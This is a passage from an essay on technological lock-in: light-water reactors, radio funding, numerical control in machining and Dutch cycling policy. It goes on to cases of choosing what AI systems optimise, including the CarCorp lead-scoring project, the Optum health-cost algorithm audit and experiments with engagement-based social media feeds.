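The designer of a nuclear reactor has to choose a coolant, which carries away the heat, and usually a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* describes the main combinations. Ordinary water (called light water) can do both jobs and costs almost nothing, but it absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, and if the water stops flowing the fuel can melt. Heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons and works with natural uranium, but is expensive to make. A reactor with a graphite moderator and a gas coolant can run hotter and turn more of its heat into electricity, but takes up more room. Some engineers preferred liquid sodium with no moderator.

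The US Navy had enriched uranium and wanted a small reactor for submarines. According to What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, which allows a very compact core, and naval engineers already knew how to maintain water pumps and pipes. Admiral Hyman Rickover developed both a water reactor and a sodium one, and the water reactor proved more reliable. Its prototype started up in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in 1955.

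President Eisenhower had by then promised the world peaceful atomic power, and the quickest way to deliver it was to build a naval reactor on land. The resulting Shippingport power station opened in 1957. It was hopelessly uneconomic, but it made its builder, Westinghouse, a supplier of civilian reactors. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, treats what followed as lock-in. The Navy's work had given light water such a head start that it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready, although many experts considered it inferior.

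Public money caused much of this entrenchment. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear technology, received about a fifth of all federal research spending just after the war, and that about 40 per cent of that went to power reactors. The government also limited what reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. This protection may have been worth as much as all the commission's spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though the estimate is very uncertain. In the mid-1960s, Westinghouse and General Electric sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. They were subsidizing early adopters, much as the owner of a promising technology might in Arthur's model.

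An admiral chose a reactor to power a submarine, and civilian officials and companies later reused the design because it already existed. Electricity customers and the people who would live near the power stations had no part in the original decision.

Light water may not have been the wrong choice, since Britain tried one of the alternatives and it went badly. Britain's first reactors used graphite because the country wanted plutonium for bombs and did not yet have a plant to enrich uranium. Its engineers kept graphite when they began generating electricity, and in 1965 the government chose a new version, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, over American water designs. "We have hit the jackpot this time," the minister of power told the House of Commons. The economist John Kay reports in *Britain’s ‘great leap forward’ was start of nuclear power failure* that the seven stations took an average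 of twenty years to complete and rarely produced what their planners had intended. France also started with gas and graphite but changed to water reactors around 1970, and Britain eventually built a water reactor at Sizewell.

This is a reason to hesitate before calling light water inferior. But it doesn't refute Cowan, because by 1965 American water reactors had already benefited from more than a decade of naval and civilian spending. If designs improve as engineers build more of them, a design that starts later will look worse whatever its merits. The British programme was path-dependent too, since its weapons scientists had chosen graphite before anyone gave much thought to the cost of electricity.

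The other alternatives to light water reactors were meant to guard against a uranium shortage, but uranium turned out to be cheap, so their main advantage was worth little. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) traces the interest in sodium-cooled breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run, to a fear that uranium would run out. In 1970 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission expected plutonium to be a predominant source of energy by 2000. Molten salt reactors, which critics of light water reactors also favour, were meant mostly to use thorium, which is more plentiful than uranium.

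Another explanation for why the United States stopped exploring reactor designs is less economic. In Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, a former employee of the Los Alamos reactor division blames Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who ran reactor development at the commission. Shaw concentrated the civilian programme on a single goal, the sodium-cooled breeder. If this is right, some alternatives to light water disappeared because an official committed the research budget to another one. This differs from Arthur's mechanism because a superior could have overruled Shaw, at least until the teams that knew how to build the other reactors had broken up.

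Light-water reactors may now be losing their dominance of the American market. Breakthrough Journal's *Five Pro-Nuclear But Myths* points out that the reactors under construction in the United States are small advanced designs, including TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and two Kairos reactors in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. Most are first-of-a-kind or demonstration plants, so it is too early to know whether utilities will buy many more.

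### Who pays for radio?

The argument over keyboards and reactors is about which design worked better. In radio, British and American stations used much the same equipment, and the main choice was who would pay for the programmes. Radio is therefore the closest historical parallel to the choice between commercial and public AI.

In the early 1920s, American stations belonged to radio manufacturers, newspapers, department stores, churches and universities. Most broadcast to sell radio sets, attract goodwill or teach. In August 1922 WEAF, a New York station owned by the telephone company AT&T, sold airtime to a property company promoting apartments for sale. The idea was unpopular. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, said it was inconceivable that Americans would allow radio "to be drowned in advertising chatter."

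Britain chose differently that same year. The Post Office already controlled wireless licences, and its officials had watched American stations interfere with one another. They persuaded the main manufacturers to form a single British Broadcasting Company, and listeners paid ten shillings a year for a licence. An official committee rejected advertising as the main source of income in 1923, and another recommended a public corporation in 1926. The BBC became one on 1 January 1927 under John Reith, who thought broadcasting should educate as well as entertain.

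In 1927 Congress created the Federal Radio Commission to regulate American radio. The following year the commission moved most stations to new frequencies. It favoured those with good equipment and programmes for a general audience, which usually meant commercial stations, many of them linked to the new national networks, NBC and CBS. University stations tended to get low power, or had to share a frequency and broadcast during the day, when their evening students were at work. Robert McChesney, in *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy* (1993), counts 95 college stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many by 1930.

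Educators, religious groups and some trade unions fought back. In 1934, as Congress was writing the Communications Act, Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed reserving a quarter of all channels for non-profit stations. The Senate rejected the proposal 42 to 23. The Act only required the new Federal Communications Commission to study the idea, and the commission advised against it in early 1935.

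The two systems soon adopted different measures of success. From 1930 American advertisers paid for regular telephone surveys of which programmes people had listened to. The BBC, which had no airtime to sell, did not set up a listener research unit until 1936. This fits the claim that how a problem is framed determines how success is measured. But the BBC did not necessarily serve its listeners better. Reith kept its Sunday programmes solemn, and in the 1930s many British families spent their Sundays listening to dance music and advertisements from Radio Luxembourg.

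American listeners would not have needed a new radio to hear more non-profit stations, so they had almost no switching cost. The owners of commercial stations had a lot to lose. A network with more stations could charge advertisers more and hire better performers, which made other stations want to join. The broadcasters also had good lawyers and lobbyists, and members of Congress liked being on the air. McChesney thinks the reformers lost because these opponents were stronger. If he is right, their defeat was not lock-in by the strict definition. A proposal to reassign a quarter of the channels would have cost somebody money, but neither side seems to have shown that the cost exceeded the benefit.

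Historians before McChesney often described commercial radio as something Americans had agreed on. He corrects them by showing that there was organised opposition, but it is harder to show that most listeners shared it. Millions listened to comedies and orchestras for free, and a vote in 1934 might well have favoured the networks.

Ronald Coase criticized the British choice in *British Broadcasting* (1950), arguing that the BBC's monopoly began largely because a single company suited the Post Office, and that its supporters found loftier reasons for it later. The monopoly was also durable. Britain had no legal commercial television until 1955 and no local commercial radio until 1973, although many people had wanted both.

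The parallel between radio and AI fails because radio frequencies are scarce. Two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, so a government had to decide who could use it. Public AI programmes can run alongside private ones, as those now under way do. They compete with companies for chips and engineers, but a government can start one without first revoking a company's licence.

### Who programs the machine?

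Radio reformers got a vote in the Senate. Machinists had much less say over the automation of their work, according to the historian David Noble in *Forces of Production* (1984). Machinists cut metal parts on lathes and milling machines, and in the 1940s engineers had two promising ways to automate these machines.

With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded every movement on tape. The machine then played the tape back to make copies. General Electric had a working system soon after the Second World War. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked from the drawing, calculated where the cutting tool should go and put the instructions on tape as numbers, so nobody had to make a first part by hand. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter blades, took an early version of the idea to the US Air Force, which began funding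 its development in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a machine in 1952.

Few firms wanted to buy numerically controlled machine tools, so in the 1950s the Air Force paid for more than a hundred and put them in its contractors' factories. It also backed APT, a programming language that could describe very complicated shapes but needed a large computer. Big aircraft companies could afford this because the government was covering much of the cost, but small workshops could not, and for years they had few simpler options. Suppliers, programmers and training courses then came to specialize in numerical control, while General Electric and other firms abandoned record-playback, a competing method.

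Noble argues that managers also liked numerical control because it moved decisions about the speed and quality of the work from machinists to an office. Record-playback left both dependent on a machinist's skill, and General Electric had just been through a major strike. Noble found engineers and managers who said this fairly openly. Machinists, their unions and the owners of small shops took no part in the choice.

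The obvious objection to Noble's account is that the Air Force needed numerical control. Its new aircraft had curved parts that a machinist could hardly cut by hand even once, so record-playback would have had nothing to record. A recording also keeps the machinist's mistakes, and a change in the drawing means making a new first part. Noble accepts that numerical control was better for some of this work, but he objects that most metal parts are much simpler and that nobody gave record-playback a comparable budget to see how far it could go. The two explanations are difficult to separate, because managers would have bought the same machine whether they wanted control over machinists or only accurate wing parts.

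Record-playback might not have protected machinists for long, because a firm that owns a good tape has less need for the machinist who recorded it. The same may be true of writers and programmers whose work has been used to train language models.

Later evidence suggests that the machines left some room for choice. In the early 1980s, Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and colleagues compared British and West German firms that used computer-controlled machine tools. The German firms were more likely to let skilled operators do the programming, while British firms more often gave it to a separate department. Noble also describes an experiment at a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, that began in 1968 and gave operators of numerically controlled machines much more responsibility. Management ended it after a few years. Noble attributes this to managers' unwillingness to give up authority,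 not to the machinery.

### Two later corrections

American radio reformers lost in 1934, but the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to non-commercial radio and television stations. Earlier decisions had made this fairly easy. When FM radio and television opened up new frequencies, the Federal Communications Commission set some aside for education, including 242 television channels in 1952. The reformers of 1934 had wanted to take channels from working stations, but these new channels were empty, so no company had to give anything up. The Ford Foundation spent years supporting the stations that used them, and by 1967 there was a loose network for Congress to fund.

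Commercial broadcasters mostly supported the law because public stations would not compete for advertising and would relieve the networks of some pressure to show educational programmes that lost money. The act therefore added a service with a different purpose and left the commercial one much as it was. The new service's weak point was its funding. The Carnegie-funded commission that proposed the system had recommended a tax on television sets, a little like the British licence fee. Congress preferred to vote the money itself, and in 2025 it took back more than $1 billion it had already approved. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting then began to close down, although many of the stations it had supported stayed on the air.

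The Dutch changed their road system. In the 1950s and 1960s Dutch planners, like those in most rich countries, widened roads, filled in canals and knocked down houses to make room for cars. By the early 1970s traffic was killing more than 3,000 people a year, including some 400 children in 1971. Parents and other campaigners formed Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"), which blocked streets and lobbied politicians. In late 1973 an oil embargo led the government to ban Sunday driving for a few weeks, and people walked and cycled on empty motorways. A cyclists' union followed in 1975. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that forecasts of gradual AI disaster leave out this kind of organised resistance and assume that societies won't react.

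The campaigners had practical advantages as well as public anger. Cycling had declined, but millions of Dutch people still did it, so it had users, repair shops and a constituency. Dutch towns were compact, and councils could change one street at a time, often when they had to dig it up anyway. In the late 1960s, residents of Delft began turning streets into shared spaces where cars had to move at walking pace, and the government gave these *woonerven* legal status in 1976. It also paid for showpiece cycle routes in Tilburg and The Hague. The routes seem to have attracted mostly people who already cycled, so in the 1980s Delft tried a network covering the whole town.

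The Dutch changed which streets cars could dominate and whose safety counted when judging a road engineer's success, even as car ownership kept rising. Changing car-first planning took decades and a lot of money, though in 1970 an observer of the new roads and demolished houses might reasonably have called it locked in.

### Why these cases cannot supply a rate

QWERTY became famous because it lasted, whereas keyboards that companies replaced after a couple of years don't become famous case studies. If fifty of a thousand early design choices end in lock-in, and historians write up forty of those fifty but only five of the rest, then 89 per cent of the published cases will show lock-in, although the true rate is 5 per cent. David was careful not to generalise from QWERTY in 1985, calling his story illustrative and saying that it did not establish "how much of the world works this way."

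Laboratory experiments avoid this kind of selection because a researcher can set up the same choice many times and count the outcomes. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes one such experiment, published by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in 2009. They tested how often people in a market stay with an inferior product and found no examples. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Their result is useful evidence on whether people can coordinate on a better available product. But the experiment did not reproduce what seems to have held the historical choices in place, such as years spent learning to type, power stations already built and lobbying.

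It is also hard to compare what happened with what might have happened. Rickover complained in the 1950s that reactors on paper were always simple, small and cheap, while those under construction were late, expensive and troubled by corrosion. Almost any abandoned alternative looks better for the same reason, because its practical problems never had a chance to appear. We can't observe the delays that record-playback factories might have caused their customers, or the dull programmes that might have aired on the non-profit channels Wagner and Hatfield wanted. Britain's gas-cooled reactors show how much an alternative's reputation can suffer once somebody builds it. Comparing countries helps, as it does with radio, but Britain and the United States differed in much more than their broadcasting laws.

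A single well-documented case can still show that something is possible. Shippingport shows that officials can reuse a design for a new purpose because it is ready, and Delft shows that a town can begin to undo an expensive choice. Case histories can also suggest what to look for in an AI company, such as skills that users would have to relearn or partners that would lose money if the company changed course. Estimating how often lock-in occurs would take a different kind of study. A researcher could list every companion app launched in a given year, record what each one measured at the start, and check five years later which of them, including those that had closed, had tried to change.

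## Fieldwork and audits: how teams turn a purpose into a target

Historians usually know which design won before they start. A researcher inside a company can watch people choose a design before anyone knows what will succeed, and an auditor with the right data can rerun a finished system with a different goal. The best studies of these kinds examine predictive models, which are older and simpler than chatbots. Each model has a target, the variable it learns to predict, so it is fairly easy to see how a team went from its purpose to a proxy for that purpose.

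### From better leads to a credit score

Passi and Barocas base their account on six months in 2017, when one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American internet company. The company owned a business they call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit records who wanted to buy a car on credit. CarCorp sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. A project manager asked for help improving the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

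Nobody had settled what made a good lead. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could arrange a loan for. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve one.

CarCorp didn't have the data for this. It had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, and dealers had little reason to do so. The data scientists urged managers to start collecting approvals. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

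The team turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. American law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, but the company had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads and planned to predict the rest. The ranges didn't line up, because one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. According to market research and trade wisdom, approval was much more likely above 500, so the model would only need to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500.

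The 476–525 range includes people on both sides of the cutoff, and the model did little better than chance in that range. Free tax statistics by zip code didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the team couldn't tell whether it was worth the price without buying it, and decided against the purchase. The company halted the project two months later.

Missing dealer records caused the biggest change of target, and the cut-off at 500 came in largely because it saved a data scientist some work. The cut-off could have mattered a lot to applicants. If one dealer often lent to people with scores around 480, CarCorp would send those people to that dealer under the matching plan, but under the cut-off no dealer would hear of them. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching is fairer, since a matching model would learn any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the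 cut-off might send dealers customers they had been overlooking. The team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

Although other parts of the framing changed, every definition of quality that Passi and Barocas report concerns what a dealer wants, not whether the loan would be good for the borrower. This is unsurprising, because the dealers were paying. The business purpose seems to have determined whom the system was for, but what it predicted depended on the available data.

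In other projects, the purpose has more influence on the outcome. Passi and Barocas cite a 2005 article by Matthew Quirk on American universities that use financial aid to attract students who can pay. A $20,000 scholarship might cover one poor student's tuition. If the university splits that money into four $5,000 discounts, it can attract four richer students who each still pay $15,000 a year, bringing in an extra $240,000 over four years. A better dataset would only make a system built for this purpose better at finding students who can pay.

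The CarCorp project is weak evidence of lock-in. The team couldn't predict dealers' decisions as it had wanted to, partly because nobody had arranged to collect data on those decisions earlier, but the dealers might have refused to provide it whenever the company asked. The cut-off also never became part of a working product that somebody later had to change. Passi and Barocas chose this project because it showed the work of defining the problem especially clearly, although they saw similar things in other projects at the company.

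CarCorp's staff kept reconsidering their target because they couldn't build a model that predicted credit scores well. If they had succeeded, they would have had less reason to ask whether credit scores were the right thing to predict.

### Costs instead of illness

A widely used American health algorithm was good at predicting its target, each patient's medical costs over the next year. It used costs on the assumption that the most expensive patients needed the most help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined how the algorithm ranked patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. At the hospital studied, patients in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the top 45 per cent.

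The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with mid-range scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

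Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble with transport and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but any accurate forecast of spending will reproduce the gap in spending.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way except for what each one predicted. These are the results for the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

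| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the group selected for help. That group accounts for about a quarter less total spending, but almost as much avoidable spending on emergencies and hospital stays. These programmes are meant partly to save money, and they do so mainly by preventing such emergencies and stays.

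News reports gave more attention to a larger figure, a rise in the proportion of Black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. It is the proportion expected in the ideal case where Black and white patients with the same score are equally ill, and none of the three new models came close to it.

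Staff who can overrule a score may still not know which way it is wrong. Doctors made the final decision for most patients, so they could have corrected the scores, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

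After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* identifies it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

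A team can easily change a target that is a single variable if the data for a better target already exist. Insurers' records included diagnoses as well as bills, so Optum could switch by relabelling its examples, whereas CarCorp would have had to persuade dealers to share their decisions. A score built from many weighted signals, such as Facebook's for ranking posts, is harder to rework.

Obermeyer and colleagues described a general release of the new version as a goal for a future round of development. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". UnitedHealth said in its own statement on the study that the researchers had confirmed how well the model predicted cost. Government Technology reported that in October 2019, New York's health and insurance regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the algorithm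 did not discriminate or stop using it. According to a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2019) that November, Optum had not commented on whether it would add the researchers' changes to its product.

UnitedHealth's statement misses the point of the study, but it may accurately describe what its customers were buying. Cost was the usual target across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. If only one company had switched to predicting illness, it would probably have looked worse in that comparison. If Optum kept the old target, it was probably not because of the expense of retraining, but more likely because of how buyers compared products.

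Other companies' algorithms may not share the problem. Milliman (2020) tested two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, and found no indication of racial bias by a similar definition. Those models use diagnoses to assess risk. Although Milliman was testing its own product, the result is plausible because what a model learns depends on its inputs as well as its target.

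*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same health programme to examine which risk factors an algorithm should use when its target is a flawed proxy. Adding information normally improves a prediction, but it can make the model better at predicting the flaw. In policing, for example, a person's neighbourhood may help to predict arrest mainly because officers patrol some areas more heavily. Leaving it out makes the model worse at predicting arrests but may make it better at predicting actual crime. A team that can't replace its proxy can therefore sometimes reduce the damage by removing inputs.

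The audit also led the University of Chicago to start an initiative in November 2019 to help health organisations examine their algorithms. According to UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*, the problem is often that an algorithm accurately predicts the wrong thing. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) therefore advises organisations to start by writing down what information an ideal algorithm would give them, before they measure any bias.

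### Would faster experiments help?

A team that follows this advice may end up with several possible targets and little time to compare them. Building a dataset, training a model and evaluating it takes time, and problems such as missing records may not show up until the end. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) cites earlier studies in which practitioners had time to try only one or a few targets and relied on intuition to choose them. By the time they discover a weakness, they have to repeat most of the work to start again.

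Automated training and AI coding tools now make each attempt much faster, which ought to encourage teams to revisit their choices. Guo and colleagues tested whether this speed leads to better choices. They recruited 48 students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning and gave them data from a survey of university life during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tasks included identifying students whose mental health had suffered and those whose academic work had suffered.

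No survey question measured either outcome directly. Each task offered ten imperfect substitutes, and participants could use one or combine two, which made 55 possible targets. The software trained a model for any target within moments and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of relevant students it found. Participants had to choose a target that suited the purpose and produced a sensitive model.

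Each participant did both tasks, using a different version of the software for each. One version only reported how well each model performed. Another also recommended the targets with the best-performing models, and a third recommended those closest in meaning to the stated goal. The last version used both criteria and put first the targets that no other target beat on both. For instance, a target that scored 0.6 for relevance and 0.65 for sensitivity would rank above one that scored 0.4 and 0.6.

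People who saw only performance figures began with relevant targets and gradually drifted towards ones that were easier to predict. Their final choices had better sensitivity but were, on average, more than one standard deviation less relevant than those of people who also saw relevance scores. They didn't seem to notice, as participants typically rated their final choice "moderately relevant" with every version of the software.

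Fast feedback therefore led people to consider more targets, but it also drew them towards whatever measures the screen showed. Showing relevance as a number kept their choices closer to the purpose. That number was a proxy, since a language model calculated it by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. Guo and colleagues found that it agreed with people's judgments about as well as those people agreed with one another. They also got the same pattern of results when they used participants' own judgments to measure relevance.

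A drift towards easier targets isn't always a mistake. Doctors would like to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, twelve hours before it begins, but the signs may be so faint then that a reliable warning three hours ahead would help more patients. Guo and colleagues gave their participants no rule for weighing relevance against performance, so no choice was strictly wrong. Managers should still worry that the software's design changed how people made the trade-off without changing how relevant they thought the result was.

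The participants were students who had at most fifteen minutes for each task, and none would be affected by the result. Experts in a subject might be less willing to give up a relevant target, but they might also have managers who ask for a better score every week.

### What researchers measure and study

Developers inherit some of their targets because they take many of their methods and tests from published research. The field's habits can therefore affect a product before any company has decided what the product is for.

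For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers line by line, all from two leading conferences and published in 2008–09 and 2018–19. They noted which qualities the researchers presented as merits. The most common included performance, efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalise to new data. Only 15 papers explained how the work connected to a social need, and only one discussed possible harm.

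A faster training method may serve many purposes, so researchers may have had a social purpose in mind even if their paper doesn't mention one. The sample is also getting old. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking for broader impact statements in 2020, so newer papers would probably mention society more often, whether or not researchers had started choosing different problems.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, looks directly at which problems environmental researchers choose. She describes a 2025 review by Gohr and colleagues of 792 articles on AI and the United Nations' development goals. Very few of the articles combined advanced AI with deep knowledge of sustainability. Satellite images dominated the environmental applications, while researchers paid much less attention to things that are harder to observe, such as soil health. Pérez-Ortiz is arguing for a change in the field's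 priorities, so she has reason to stress the neglect, but the pattern resembles CarCorp's on a larger scale, in that researchers study what they have data for.

OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* summarises a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues, who used the abstracts of about 100,000 AI papers to measure how widely their topics varied. Variety grew from the late 2000s, then levelled off and began to fall in the mid-2010s, even as the number of papers rose quickly. Research became concentrated on a few topics in deep learning, the family of methods behind today's chatbots.

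Companies took part in a fifth of the AI papers in 2020. Klinger and colleagues found that company research was narrower than university research, even after allowing for the number of papers each organisation produced. Companies concentrated on computer vision, language, large-scale computing, and uses such as search and targeted advertising. They did less work on health and on AI's effects on society. Other researchers cited company papers more often, which may have spread these priorities, although Klinger and colleagues couldn't show that companies caused the narrowing. Research at some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, was also less varied than their size would suggest.

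The OECD essay warns of a "premature lock-in" to deep learning because a popular method attracts better software, chips and trained staff, which would fit Arthur's model. But it also accepts that the field may simply have stopped wasting effort on dead ends. Deep learning's achievements since 2020 have made that explanation more plausible. To show lock-in, someone would need to identify a method that could have done better with similar investment, which is as difficult here as it was with nuclear reactors.

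A field can also narrow its methods without narrowing its goals. Developers can build a companion, a work assistant and a government service from the same language model, which they could not have done with the specialised systems of 2010. The small share of company research devoted to health in 2020 is therefore more worrying for the social goals of AI than the dominance of deep learning. The health share is also easier to correct, because a public funder can pay for health research without finding a replacement for deep learning.

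## Controlled experiments: giving a feed or a chatbot a different objective

Obermeyer and colleagues retrained a health algorithm on new targets and compared the lists of patients it produced, but no patient's care changed as a result. Social media researchers can change what people see while they use an app. If two randomly chosen groups differ only in how the app ranks posts, any later difference between them comes from the ranking or from chance.

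The usual comparison is with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. An engagement feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to click, share, reply to or watch them.

### What engagement ranking selects

In the spring of 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply, retweet or linger on the tweet for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined which tweets this kind of ranking selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the top ten tweets from each person's engagement feed, along with the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

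Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 of the chronological feed's standard deviation. A shift of this size would make an average chronological tweet angrier than about two thirds of the tweets in that feed. Hostility towards political opponents was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Of the political tweets in the engagement feed, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. The engagement tweets also made people angrier and lowered their opinion of their political opponents, though they made people slightly happier as well.

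When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like these, users rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement feed kept people on the site longer. At least for politics, then, people's behavior did not match what they said they wanted.

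Part of the reason may be how X weighs different kinds of engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a questionnaire about 19 values, including humility and hedonism. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East that people reply much less often than they click "like", and tend to reply to posts that clash with their values. X treats a reply as a much stronger signal than a like, so a user who argues with a post gets more posts like it. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, apparently because they objected more to the posts they replied to.

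If this is right, "engagement" is too broad a name for the objective. X could give likes more weight and replies less and still rank by engagement, but the feed might look quite different.

A feed can also rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less hostile than the engagement feed. However, nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would have seen fewer tweets from Republicans overall and fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans.

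The scale had only three answers (yes, indifferent and no), so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer favoured the reader's own side. The researchers had few tweets to work with, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them. With millions of posts to choose from, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

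People can also set their own objective. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls that let users set how much weight their feed gave to different values. The resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. But Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that only 1 or 2 per cent of users adjust such controls in practice. Nearly everybody therefore gets the platform's default objective.

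Users' ratings of a feed can be a poor guide to how it affects their beliefs. In an experiment, Jason Burton and colleagues showed 1,000 Americans feeds of three posts on topics such as religion and the regulation of social media, using one of five rankings. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports that a personalised engagement feed, made of posts that people with the same politics had approved, left participants with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. They still rated its posts as more insightful, so a platform that relied on those ratings would have kept that feed. People see far more than three posts in an evening of scrolling, however, so the effect may differ in ordinary use.

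### Do different feeds change people?

During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and attitudes did not change significantly.

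In a companion experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked with 23,377 Facebook users. For one group, they moved down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts fell from 54 to 36 per cent of what people in that group saw, but none of eight political attitudes changed measurably. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

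*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* argues that Guess and colleagues, in their chronological feed experiment, overlooked emergency changes Facebook had made to its feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the experiment, they were therefore testing an algorithm that limited misinformation more than usual. This matters most for their findings on untrustworthy content.

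Later experiments targeted particular kinds of post. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to change people's X feeds without the platform's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and the extension moved them within the feed. The experiment followed 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Its main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. Showing people less of this content narrowed that gap by 2.1 degrees on a thermometer scale from 0 to 100.

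Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 participants. They kept the platforms' own rankings for a control group and tested five alternatives:

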